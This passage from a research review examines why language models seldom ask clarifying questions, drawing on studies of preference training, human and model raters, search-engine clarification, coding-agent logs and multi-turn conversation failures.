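GPT-3.5 asked for clarification less often than people in every setting, though the human persuaders rarely did so either. The gap in follow-up questions varied much more across settings and nearly disappeared in the English lessons. These conversations also differ considerably from ordinary chatbot requests. A supporter who hears that someone's friends are upset about a job change may ask "Are you happy about the new position?" because asking is part of the support, whether or not the supporter needs more information.

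Shaikh and colleagues also measured whether models and people used each act at the same points, since a model could match the human rate by asking at random moments. For clarifications, GPT-3.5's agreement with people was practically chance, with an average kappa of 0.002. Two therapists or counsellors who independently wrote the next message in 50 support conversations had a kappa of 0.48, although that figure is based on only four clarifications. When GPT-3.5 was told to clarify, follow up and acknowledge more, its clarification rate in the support conversations rose from zero to 1.2%, but agreement on where to clarify was still no better than chance.

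To find the cause, the researchers trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested it on the support conversations throughout training. Supervised fine-tuning on example chats made no detectable difference to agreement with people. Agreement fell during DPO on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. Across ten checkpoints, the correlation between the amount of DPO and agreement was −0.78 for clarifications, −0.70 for follow-up questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

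They also examined Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on a mixture of human feedback, some with DPO and others with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains the assistant against a reward model.

| Model, on the support conversations | Messages with a clarification | Agreement with people on where to clarify |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral after fine-tuning | 0.47% | 0.12 |
| Mistral after fine-tuning and DPO | 0.93% | 0.10 |
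| Llama before any chat training | 3.01% | 0.14 |
| Llama after fine-tuning | 2.24% | 0.14 |
| Llama after fine-tuning and DPO | 2.11% | 0.05 |
| Llama after fine-tuning and PPO | 2.58% | 0.07 |

Neither preference method clearly made clarifications rarer. The rate rose for Mistral, although the difference is within the margin of error, and it also rose for Llama under PPO. Agreement about when to clarify fell. Llama's clarification rate dropped most during the earlier fine-tuning stage, which fits the rival idea that models learn to answer, before any rater is involved, from example conversations.

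The results for follow-up questions support the claim about preference training more clearly. For Llama, the rate of these questions fell from 15.2% after fine-tuning to 11.2% with DPO and 12.1% with PPO. But a drop in questions like "Are you happy about the new position?" doesn't show that the model has become less likely to ask for clarification when a request is unclear.

The clarification results also rest on very few messages. The support conversations contained 22 messages each, about half of them by the supporter, so a model had roughly 1,100 at most to rewrite. Mistral's clarification rates therefore correspond to no more than about five messages before DPO and ten after it. The ten checkpoints all came from one training run, and Shaikh and colleagues started DPO from the fine-tuning checkpoint that had agreed best with people. Some of that checkpoint's lead was probably luck, so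 agreement could have fallen afterwards regardless of the preference data.

In the UltraFeedback preference dataset, 13.77% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected ones. About 43 of every 100 replies with a question were preferred, compared with the 50 expected if questions made no difference. The dataset is large enough to rule out chance as the cause.

This pattern fits the claim, but the count covers every question in a reply, including quiz questions the user asked for, rhetorical questions, and "Would you like to know more?" at the end of a full answer. Shaikh and colleagues also did not adjust for the quality of the replies. If weaker models both ask more questions and make more mistakes, replies with questions will lose more often even if raters don't mind questions.

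Shaikh and colleagues suggest that non-experts judging a single step may agree on obvious virtues such as accuracy, relevance and clarity, which would favour immediately useful replies. That may be true, but GPT-4, not people, chose the preferred replies in UltraFeedback, so the dataset can't confirm it.

### What people choose

People preferred clarifying questions in the closest direct test, though its set-up removed the supposed source of bias. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) took 100 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and had three people compare two ways of handling each one. The assistant could list the answers to every reading, or ask which reading the person meant and then give the matching answer. Most raters preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the list in 33. The other eight had no majority.

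All three raters agreed on the clarifying question 23 times and on the list five times. They agreed on the list only when there were three or fewer interpretations. The loss rule would predict this, because a longer list takes more effort to read. People who preferred the question mentioned ease of use and conciseness, while those who preferred the list found it clearer and more specific.

These raters knew that a fitting answer would follow the question, which no real assistant guarantees, so their labels were close to double-turn labels. The researchers' own system scored only 40.5 out of 100 when it had to answer after a clarification. The alternative was also an answer covering several interpretations rather than a single guess. The test therefore shows that people don't object to being asked a question when they expect it to work, but not what they would choose if they saw a question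 on its own beside a confident answer.

Large collections of human votes come closer to that situation, because raters choose between replies as they stand. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, used a model to label which reply in each pair showed a trait more strongly, then checked how far those labels matched people's preferences. One of the 40 traits was ending with a follow-up question. Their measure, called strength, is

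strength = (2a − 1) × s

where s is the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the two replies, and a is how often people preferred the reply with more of it. A positive value means that people tended to choose replies with the trait. The last column below works a out from their published figures.

| Source of the human votes | Pairs in which the trait applied | Strength | Approximate share of those pairs won by the reply ending with a question |
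|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | 20% | −0.03 | 43% |
| MultiPref, rated by experts and non-experts | 13% | +0.02 | 58% |
| PRISM, mostly on controversial topics | 28% | +0.04 | 57% |

People voted slightly against replies that ended with a question in one collection and slightly for them in two. A strong general dislike of questions should have appeared in all three. But most of these prompts were probably clear enough to answer, and the closing questions include offers of more help after a complete answer. The comparison also shows only a correlation, as Findeis and colleagues stress. A reply that ended with a question might have won because it was friendlier or more accurate.

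Chatbot Arena voters had other preferences that could still count against a clarifying question. They favoured longer, more structured and more confident replies, and tended to reject replies that were concise or admitted uncertainty. A short question on its own is concise, unformatted and openly uncertain, so it could lose for reasons that have little to do with how much it would help later in the conversation. Even a rater who learned what happened next might mark it down for looking thin.

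Neither study had people choose between a clarifying question and a single direct answer to the same unclear request while seeing only the next reply. The direct human evidence for the claim is therefore weak and mixed.

### When a model does the rating

Developers often replace human raters with a model because it is faster and costs less. In MultiPref, GPT-4 Turbo rated the same pairs as the human raters. Findeis and colleagues found that it favoured much the same traits as they did, usually a little more strongly. The strength of the preference for long replies was 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.30 to 0.32 for experts. Replacing experts with this model could therefore increase the advantage of a long answer over a short question, although replacing them with non-experts would have almost the same effect.

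A rater's bias toward its own style could add to this. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-4, the rater for UltraFeedback, tends to favor its own replies and those of models trained to respond similarly. Herlihy and colleagues found that GPT-4 mostly answered underspecified requests directly. If it also favors replies that resemble its own, models trained on its ratings would learn the same habit. This is plausible, but the UltraFeedback count can't distinguish such a bias from a reasonable preference for better replies.

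The evidence here that model raters mark down questions is somewhat stronger than the evidence that people do, because UltraFeedback shows a consistent preference for replies without questions. Neither result isolates a model's choice between asking a clarifying question and answering directly.

### Telling the rater what the user meant

Raters often have to judge answers without knowing enough about the user to tell whether they are good. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness looks fine until the rater learns that the user has high blood pressure.

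The researchers collected 3,580 requests from five datasets used to test chat models and had GPT-4o classify them. It classified 76% as open-ended, with many possible good answers, about 18% as lacking essential information, and fewer than 2% as having several meanings. Three models all classified 1,881 of the requests as needing more context. For these, the researchers generated follow-up questions with possible answers, covering details such as the budget for a trip to Switzerland or the age of a child in speech therapy.

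Raters then compared answers from two models, seeing either the request alone or the request with a set of these details. Context raised agreement between model raters by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points and between human raters by about 3 to 5. It also made both kinds of rater 5 to 7 points less likely to justify their choice by surface features such as style. In some cases, it changed which model came out ahead.

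In one condition, the raters received details that the models hadn't had when writing their answers. The raters could therefore see when a guess didn't suit the user, which they can't do in the single-turn problem. The results support the idea that raters without context reward answers for looking good. But Malaviya and colleagues only compared answers with other answers, so they didn't measure how context would affect the rating of a clarifying question.

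Telling raters what the user meant might not help a clarifying question very much. In the football example, raters who learn that the user meant soccer can see that "Joe Burrow" is wrong and may choose the question. Raters who learn that the user meant American football still see a right answer next to a reply without one. The direct answer would win about 60 to 40, just as it did when raters had their own sport in mind.

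Automated raters also have to use the context they receive. Pitis and colleagues tested this with more than 20,000 synthetic examples in which changing the context reversed which of two replies was better. Existing reward models and model judges did better with context than without it, but sometimes failed to take it fully into account. A 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task did better than GPT-4 Turbo and the much larger Llama 3 70B on the datasets they tested. An off-the-shelf reward model may therefore reward a wrong guess even when the conversation contains enough information to show that it is wrong.

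### What rating instructions ask for

Raters follow instructions as well as their instincts, and those instructions could require them to consider the user's next message or leave them to compare the two replies as if the conversation ended there.

Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2022 work on training a helpful and harmless assistant as an example of standard single-turn rating. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulated human feedback to make research on it cheaper, left the final decision to its raters' judgement and preference. But it kept only the 16 candidates who agreed most with its researchers on 25 test questions, so the researchers' tastes had some influence on what counted as good rating. If the researchers had an opinion about clarifying questions, the raters would have tended to share it.

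Wang and colleagues went further in the instructions for their own dataset, which contains more than 40,000 comparisons by human raters. They told raters that "it is ok to assume that the conversation may continue further" and that the best reply is sometimes a clarifying question instead of an attempt at the task. When a request is ambiguous, raters should generally prefer the reply that addresses the ambiguity. If two replies seem equally good, raters should slightly prefer the shorter one, which would usually be the question.

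These instructions conflict with the simple picture of raters who must treat every reply as the last. But the same document also limits when raters can criticize a direct answer. They may tick a box saying that a reply should have addressed an ambiguity only if ignoring it made the reply confusing or misleading. They must not tick it when the reply follows a natural interpretation of the request. A reply that guesses the most likely reading therefore usually avoids this criticism, which is sensible when a wrong guess has minor consequences but riskier when the consequences are serious.

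The instructions also tell raters to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, where a wrong guess can do serious harm and a question is often worth the delay. Raters also skip requests to summarise an attached file whose contents aren't in the conversation, where information is clearly missing. There are good reasons for both rules, but they leave the reward model with fewer training examples in which asking is plainly right.

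The way Wang and colleagues combine ratings could also remove support for a question. Three to five raters compare each pair of replies and say whether one is slightly better, better or much better than the other. The researchers then average the three ratings that agree most. Suppose five people rate the football replies, three with American football in mind and two with soccer. The first three call the direct answer slightly better (one point each), because a question would only have delayed them a moment. The other two call the question much better (three points each), because the answer was useless to them. Across all five raters, the question leads by six points to three, but the three ratings that agree most are the ones for the answer, so the final label favours the answer.

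That example is hypothetical, and filtering out stray ratings is normally a way to improve the data. Wang and colleagues report high agreement among the ratings they kept, but they don't report how often raters preferred a clarifying question to a direct answer. The instructions show that developers can ask raters to look beyond the next reply, but raters may not do so, because imagining a useful exchange takes more effort than reading an existing answer.

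### Labels that wait for the user's reply

Zhang and colleagues replaced this imagined exchange with an actual one, although between models. Their criticism of human raters was speculation. Their experiments tested a different way of producing labels and didn't test the criticism on people.

For each factual question, they started with the answers that human annotators had given and created one simulated user for each answer. The labelling then went as follows:

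1. A model wrote six candidate clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A user simulator, which knew the answer each user wanted, replied to every clarifying question on that user's behalf.
3. Another model answered the original question in light of each reply.
4. Each clarifying question received a score equal to the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer received a score in the same way, without the extra exchange.

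The score for a clarifying question is

(1/k) Σ EM(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

where k is the number of simulated users, yᵢ is the answer that user i wants, ŷᵢ is the answer the user gets, and EM is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 otherwise. If a question and a direct answer tied, the direct answer won, which discouraged questions that made no difference.

DPO then trained the assistant on the resulting pairs. A question is the preferred reply whenever it leads more users to the right answer, so this training makes useful questions more likely, though DPO could suppress questions with other preference data.

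The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the assistant's answers matched those the simulated users wanted.

| How the assistant responds and what trained it | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers; fine-tuning only | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks; fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks; DPO with a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
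| Always asks; DPO with double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers; fine-tuning only | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Asks or answers; DPO with double-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The comparison most relevant to raters is between two kinds of DPO for assistants that always ask a question, one using a reward model's rankings and the other using double-turn labels. The reward model was trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn preferences. Its rankings improved Llama 2 by 2.4 points over fine-tuning but made little difference to the other two models, while double-turn labels improved all three by about 5 to 7 points. The reward model's rankings were evidently a poor guide to which questions would lead to a right answer.

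But it only ranked questions against other questions. A rater can be bad at telling a useful question from a useless one without marking down questions in general. The 4.5-point advantage for double-turn labels on Llama 2 therefore shows that seeing the outcome helps a rater choose a better question. It doesn't show that the reward model would have chosen an answer over a question.

The last two rows do involve a choice between asking and answering. With double-turn labels, Llama 2 went from asking about 12% of the time to 56%, Llama 3 from 40% to 57% and Gemma from 43% to 61%. How raters assign preferences can clearly change how often a model asks. Testing the conversational explanation, though, would have required a matching model trained on single-turn labels for the same mixture of questions and answers, which Zhang and colleagues didn't include. If that model had asked less often than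 the fine-tuned model it started from, the result would have directly supported the claim.

Some of the benefit of asking may also have come from hints in the simulated user's replies. On questions with only one annotated answer, where there was little to clarify, always asking with double-turn labels raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3, a larger gain than on the ambiguous questions. The simulated user already knew the answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained it word for word, but other replies could still narrow down the possibilities for a model that didn't know it. The researchers count this as a further benefit of clarifying questions, but a real user looking for an answer usually can't give such hints.

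Creating one user for each answer also gives a rare reading as much weight as the obvious one, as in the tests by Dutta and colleagues. This biases the labels towards asking, and the tie rule corrects the bias only when the question brings no improvement.

The trained models were still not very good at deciding when to ask. Llama 2's choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for a model that asked equally often at random. It did better at recognising when it could simply answer, getting 61.9% of those cases right against 55.4% for the random baseline. Some later work does not use raters' preferences for this decision. *When and What to Ask* (2026) sets the rewards by hand, giving −2 for answering too early and up to +1 for a question that covers everything missing.

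## How users respond to being asked

Raters usually judge a clarifying question without needing anything from the conversation, whereas users have a goal, have to answer the question, and see what the assistant does with their reply. The fault is in the rating if users welcome good questions that raters mark down, but if users dislike those questions too, models that answer first may be giving people what they want.

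In most of the studies below, people liked relevant questions that were easy to answer. But after answering them, they checked the assistant's work less carefully, so their satisfaction is an unreliable measure of whether a question was worth asking.

### Questions above the search results

Much of the research on real users concerns Bing, Microsoft's search engine. For some queries, Bing shows a clarifying question above the results, such as "What version of Windows are you looking for?", with up to five answers to click.

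In *Generating Clarifying Questions for Information Retrieval*, Zamani, Dumais and colleagues (2020) had 24 people do their everyday searches for two weeks with a search engine that asked clarifying questions. The participants rated the feature 9.14 out of 10 and said in interviews that the questions made them more confident that the search engine understood them. In an earlier round of interviews, five people said they didn't mind irrelevant questions, and one compared them to eBay offering hair curlers to someone who had looked at iPhones.

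The researchers then spent a week testing two ways of introducing clickable answers on Bing, with 2.5 million users each. One version used a clarifying question and the other used the heading "select one to refine your search". People clicked 48.57% more often when they saw the question. The question itself seems to have attracted people, though clicks show interest and don't establish that it helped them.

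Users can ignore one of these questions with almost no effort because the results are just below it. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) contrasts this with a spoken assistant, which has to choose between asking and answering. A chat assistant that sends only a question is in much the same position as the spoken one. The Bing studies therefore show that people like having a question available, but they provide less evidence about whether people will accept one that delays the answer.

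People also responded to some questions far more often than others. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) studied 74.6 million occasions when Bing displayed a question. General questions such as "What would you like to know about…?" were common but drew relatively few clicks. Specific ones, such as "Who are you shopping for?", drew many more, and click rates varied by as much as 500% between question types.

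Questions about ambiguous queries got less than half as many clicks as questions about queries with several aspects. The researchers suggest that an ambiguous query often has one dominant meaning, which the top results already cover, so people skip the question. The loss rule would predict this.

Dissatisfaction, measured by how often people quickly left a result or reworded their query, was 16.6% lower in sessions where people used the question than in Bing searches overall. The researchers warn that the comparison isn't fully representative, because Bing shows no question for many queries. People also chose whether to click, so those who did may have differed from other searchers in ways unrelated to the question.

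In *MIMICS* (2020), a collection of clarifying questions from a search engine, users engaged more with questions about longer queries, while annotators, who only rated the questions, gave higher quality ratings to those about single-word queries. The annotators weren't necessarily wrong, because clicks and quality ratings measure different things. But a developer who relied on the ratings could end up with questions that fewer people use.

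### Questions that make a search worse

In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found that high-quality questions improved both search performance and satisfaction, but low- and medium-quality questions were harmful. The researchers suggest that letting people search without help may be better than asking them questions of lower quality.

Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, studied what happens when a system asks several questions during one search. They had 89 people complete web search tasks, one of which was to gather information for a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. A low-quality question for this task asked what the person wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. A medium-quality one asked whether they needed information about Bellevue in Nebraska. A high-quality one asked "Which Bellevue are you interested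 in?" and included the right city among its options.

| Questions shown during the search | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Rated helpful | Rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 50% |
| Low-quality only | 3.00 | 22% | 70% |
| Middling only | 3.63 | 50% | 33% |
| High-quality only | 3.65 | 72% | 12% |
| One after every query, including some of high quality | 3.32 | 62% | 28% |

Helpfulness ratings differ clearly between good and bad questions, but the evidence on satisfaction is weaker. Satisfaction was 0.65 points higher with high-quality questions than with low-quality ones, but each differed from the score with no questions by only about a third of a point. Those differences are small compared with the variation in individual ratings, and the researchers don't mark either as statistically significant. Middling questions also did nearly as well on satisfaction as high-quality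 ones, unlike in the 2023 study. Some of the advantage of high-quality questions follows from their definition, since a question had to be highly helpful for the task to count as high-quality.

The last row matters most for chat assistants. When people saw a question after every query, their average satisfaction was no higher than with no questions, even though some of the questions were good. An assistant that can't tell its good questions from its bad ones could lose the benefit of asking.

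These results also help in judging raters. A rater who marks down the hospital question agrees with the users. There is a problem only if the rater also marks down "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" for not containing an answer.

### How many questions people will answer

The number of questions people tolerate depends heavily on how much work each one takes. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) gave online shoppers a product to find and asked them whether various features were relevant to it. The shoppers could answer "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure", and typically took about five seconds per question. After each answer they saw an updated grid of 16 products, and they could stop at any time.

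The researchers ran two versions of the system, each with different shoppers. One version replaced any mistaken answer with the correct one before choosing the next question, and the other used the shopper's answers as given.

| | Mistakes corrected | Shoppers' own answers used |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product, average | 11.4 | 21 |
| Questions answered per product, median | 7 | 14 |
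| Stopped because they had found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

Shoppers in the second group answered about twice as many questions but were less happy with the system. Their mistakes had misled it, so they needed more questions to reach the product. Users can therefore answer many questions because the system is working poorly, not just because they are patient.

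Shoppers gave wrong answers 12% to 17% of the time, even though they had just read a description of the product. An assistant that treats every reply as correct will sometimes become more confident after asking a question even though it has moved further from what the user wants.

People answer fewer questions when they have to write the replies. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), 76 people were shown a photograph and described it so that an image generator could recreate it. An assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and people could stop at any point and get their image. They answered a median of three questions per round.

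Each person tried two assistants, the small model Qwen3-8B and a version of it that the researchers had trained to ask more useful questions. With the trained version, people answered fewer questions on average (2.8 versus 4.9) and finished sooner (440 seconds versus 534), and their answers brought the image closer to the photograph. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough.

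The trained version asked fewer questions but required more reading and writing overall. Its questions were about 21 words longer and people's replies about 17 words longer, so the average exchange rose from 195 words to 267. Counting only questions would therefore underestimate the effort it required. The longer questions may also have made people stop sooner, although the images were better, which suggests that people had conveyed more by then.

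We can't infer from either study when an ordinary user would give up in annoyance, because the researchers paid participants, gave them a set target and, in the image study, offered them a chance at a bonus. Someone who wants a quick answer from a chatbot might close the window at the first question.

### More satisfied and less careful

Most of these studies measured only whether people liked the questions or got better results. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how questions affect the way people treat the answer that follows. They assigned 180 people to two equal groups and gave each person three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York. In one group the assistant answered immediately, and in the other it first asked two questions, each with two options.

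Each decision had three parts, and each part had a stated requirement and a preference left open. In the smart lock task, one requirement was to have the lock installed within a week. The assistant could ask whether the person wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

The researchers controlled the errors by assembling the answers from prewritten paragraphs. Each person got one answer that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, someone who chose to install the lock themselves might get an installation plan that involved a two-week delivery. Every answer followed the person's stated preferences, and people could spot an error by comparing the answer with the requirements, which stayed on the screen.

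| | No questions | Two questions first | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faulty answers in which people pointed out the error | 38% | 30% | No |
| Felt that the assistant understood them (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
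| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |

Users rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort. This counts against the idea that models answer first because users dislike questions, at least when the questions are relevant and take one click to answer.

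The questions also made people more willing to accept the answers that followed. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct answers and 13 for faulty ones, so people remained about as good at telling the two apart. This would mostly save them time if the assistant were reliable, but they would act on more bad answers if it often broke their requirements.

Some of the increase in acceptance came from answers that better matched people's preferences. When the assistant didn't ask about a preference, it chose an option at random, so people sometimes wanted a change simply because they disliked the option. Such requests fell from 19% of answers to 11% when the assistant asked first. Someone who rejected a faulty answer for this reason may never have noticed the error, so the acceptance rates probably overstate how much vigilance fell. People also pointed out the error less often, which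 is a more direct measure of vigilance, but that drop could be due to chance.

The comparison within the group that answered questions is more informative. People accepted the answer unchanged 60% of the time when the error was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% of the time when it was in the part it hadn't asked about. They pointed out the error 23% and 37% of the time, respectively. Both differences were statistically significant.

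Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have felt that they and the assistant had settled the parts they discussed, or they may have looked less closely at those paragraphs because the content matched their choices. The study can't separate these explanations because only the parts the assistant had asked about were sure to match a person's preferences. A future study could do so by collecting everyone's preferences in advance and giving both groups answers that match them. Any remaining difference would then come from the exchange itself.

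Faster reading also has a simpler explanation, which is that people who had answered questions already knew two of the topics before the answer appeared. The total left out the time they spent on the questions, so they may have saved no time overall.

This result is a problem for anyone who wants to judge questions by user satisfaction. Both groups got faulty answers two times out of three, yet the group that answered questions was more satisfied. The answers they received did suit their preferences better. But a developer who rewarded questions according to satisfaction would reward this assistant even though it kept breaking users' stated requirements. The penalty for asking a question, c in the loss rule, should also include any errors that people stop catching because of the question.

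Labelling the whole exchange instead of single turns doesn't necessarily solve this. Human raters who answer the clarifying question themselves before judging the final reply could overlook the same errors as these participants. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by checking each final answer against a known correct answer. For open-ended requests, a developer could check the reply separately against the user's stated requirements and use satisfaction only for matters of taste.

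The experiment doesn't settle whether raters undervalue questions, because nobody rated the same questions without seeing what followed. A direct test would be to show a separate group of raters each question beside an immediate answer. If those raters chose the immediate answer while users were more satisfied after being asked, the problem would be the rating method.

### When a coding agent stops to ask

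Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed logs from about 500,000 real-world sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent can stop to ask the user something, and the user can interrupt it while it works.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted more as tasks became more complex, but their rate rose more slowly, and the agent asked more often than they interrupted. According to a secondary account from Cosmic, a software company, the agent asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks and people interrupted in 7.1%, which would make questions more than twice as common as interruptions on those tasks.

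Anthropic also had Claude group the reasons for stopping. The most common ones were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
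| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about vague or incomplete requests. Some choices between approaches probably involved preferences the user hadn't stated, but others may have been technical decisions the agent could have made itself. The overall rate of stopping is therefore a poor estimate of how often the agent asks about an underspecified request.

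Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that the agent also missed chances to ask. Almost a third of interruptions supplied context or corrected something, and the agent might have got some of that information earlier by asking. But people also interrupt to fix plain mistakes, which asking would not have prevented. Interrupting doesn't always mean the user is annoyed. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, partly because they more often let the agent work without approving each step.

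Anthropic interprets the rise in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Product features, such as a mode for planning before work starts, could also affect how often Claude asks. Complex tasks have more points at which to ask, so even an agent that asked at random moments might ask more often on them.

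We can't tell from the logs whether the questions were needed. A user who answers one may be supplying an essential detail or confirming what the agent would have done anyway. To find out, researchers could rerun a sample of the tasks without letting the agent ask questions, then ask the original users whether the finished work still did what they wanted.

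## What an early answer does to the rest of the conversation

The loss rule favours a direct answer when r, the loss from having to correct a mistake, is small. In a chat r looks small because the user can just send another message, and in chat logs users often do. But r is small only if the assistant uses the correction well. In the largest test of this, models often didn't, even when the user told them they were wrong and repeated every requirement.

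### Revealing a task one piece at a time

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took tasks from existing benchmarks and revealed them gradually. The six kinds of task were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. A language model split each task into pieces, and two of the researchers reviewed every split.

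In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. The table shows the five pieces of the problem and what a model could work out after each.

| Turn | What the user reveals | What follows so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question: how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight? | Nothing |
| 2 | The fight is with his sister | Nothing |
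| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | Nothing, without a target |
| 4 | He wants 60 | 60 / 20 = 3 hours, if none melt |
| 5 | 2 melt every 15 minutes | 8 melt an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 60 / 12 = 5 hours |

A model that answers "three hours" at turn 4 has done the sum correctly but assumed that the snowballs last. At turn 5 it has to drop that assumption and redo the calculation.

For most of the tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It was given the whole task and revealed at most one piece per message. The model being tested was not told that the request was incomplete. Laban and colleagues scored every answer the tested model attempted and kept the best score, so it had several chances to be right, while a model given the complete task had one.

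They compared these conversations with two controls. In one, the model got the original task in a single message. In the other, it got all the pieces in a single message as a bulleted list, to check whether splitting and rewording the task had lost any information. They ran every task ten times in each condition on each of 15 models, for more than 200,000 conversations.

### How far the scores fell

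With the bulleted list, models scored 95% as high as on the original tasks, so the rewording lowered scores only slightly. When the pieces arrived over several turns, models scored an average of 61% as high. The table gives GPT-4.1's scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Original | Bulleted list | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97 | 89 | 73 |
| Database queries | 93 | 87 | 46 |
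| Tool calls | 95 | 99 | 63 |
| Maths problems | 92 | 90 | 71 |
| Table captions | 55 | 54 | 29 |
| Summaries | 27 | 27 | 13 |

The last two rows provide little evidence about premature closure, because in those tasks the model had to produce an updated caption or summary at every turn and could not wait or ask questions.

Every model did worse on average, including the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1. The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, so the drop may be larger or smaller in current models.

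Laban and colleagues divided the fall into lost ability and lost reliability. For the ten scores S that a model got on one task, they defined

aptitude = P₉₀(S)

unreliability = P₉₀(S) − P₁₀(S)

where P₉₀ and P₁₀ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. On average, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same task.

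So the models could usually still do the tasks, but much less consistently. Part of this pattern comes from how aptitude and unreliability are defined, though. If a model goes from solving a maths problem ten times out of ten to six times out of ten, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability jumps from 0 to 100. Separating the two measures shows that results varied from run to run, but doesn't explain why.

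GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 points when the temperature of both the assistant and the simulated user was set to zero, so random variation in sampling wasn't the whole cause. In a separate test on more complex tasks, splitting each task into just two pieces was enough to raise GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 points to 49.

Receiving a task over several turns doesn't always make a model's answers worse. GPT-4o translated German documents just as well when it got them two sentences at a time as when it got them all at once. New sentences leave the earlier translation unchanged, whereas in a math problem about making snowballs, learning that some melt changes the whole answer.

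### Telling the model that it was wrong

The simulated user rarely said that an answer was wrong and usually just supplied the next piece of information. A real user might object more clearly, so Laban and colleagues also tried an explicit correction on the four kinds of task with right-or-wrong answers. After revealing everything, the simulated user told the model that its earlier answers were incorrect, listed all the requirements and asked it to try again.

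| How the model got the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original task in one message | 87% | 93% |
| Bulleted list in a new conversation | 84% | 91% |
| Over several turns | 50% | 59% |
| Over several turns, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 62% | 65% |
| Over several turns, then a correction with the full list | 67% | 77% |

The correction recovered only about half of the loss. GPT-4o got 91% of tasks right when given the list in a new conversation, but 77% when given it after a conversation that had gone wrong. The information was the same, so something in the earlier messages was still lowering its accuracy.

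Old answers probably account for some of this. When models reached a correct Python function over several turns, it was 27% longer than one written from the original task, which suggests that they kept adding to earlier attempts instead of starting again. But models also neglected the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from the latest message, compared with 8% each for the second and third messages. A model that overlooks earlier messages would do badly even if it had never answered too soon.

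These results imply a larger r. GPT-4o's scores imply that the correction rescued about 43% of the conversations that had failed. Suppose correcting the model takes the user 0.5 units of effort, and starting over when the correction fails takes another 1. Then r = 0.5 + 0.57 × 1 = 1.07. If answering a question takes 0.1, the assistant should answer directly only when it is at least 91% sure of the user's meaning, up from 80% when corrections always work. Users can reduce the effort by giving up on the conversation sooner. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to consolidate all the requirements, then pasting the result into a new chat.

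### Whether answering early is to blame

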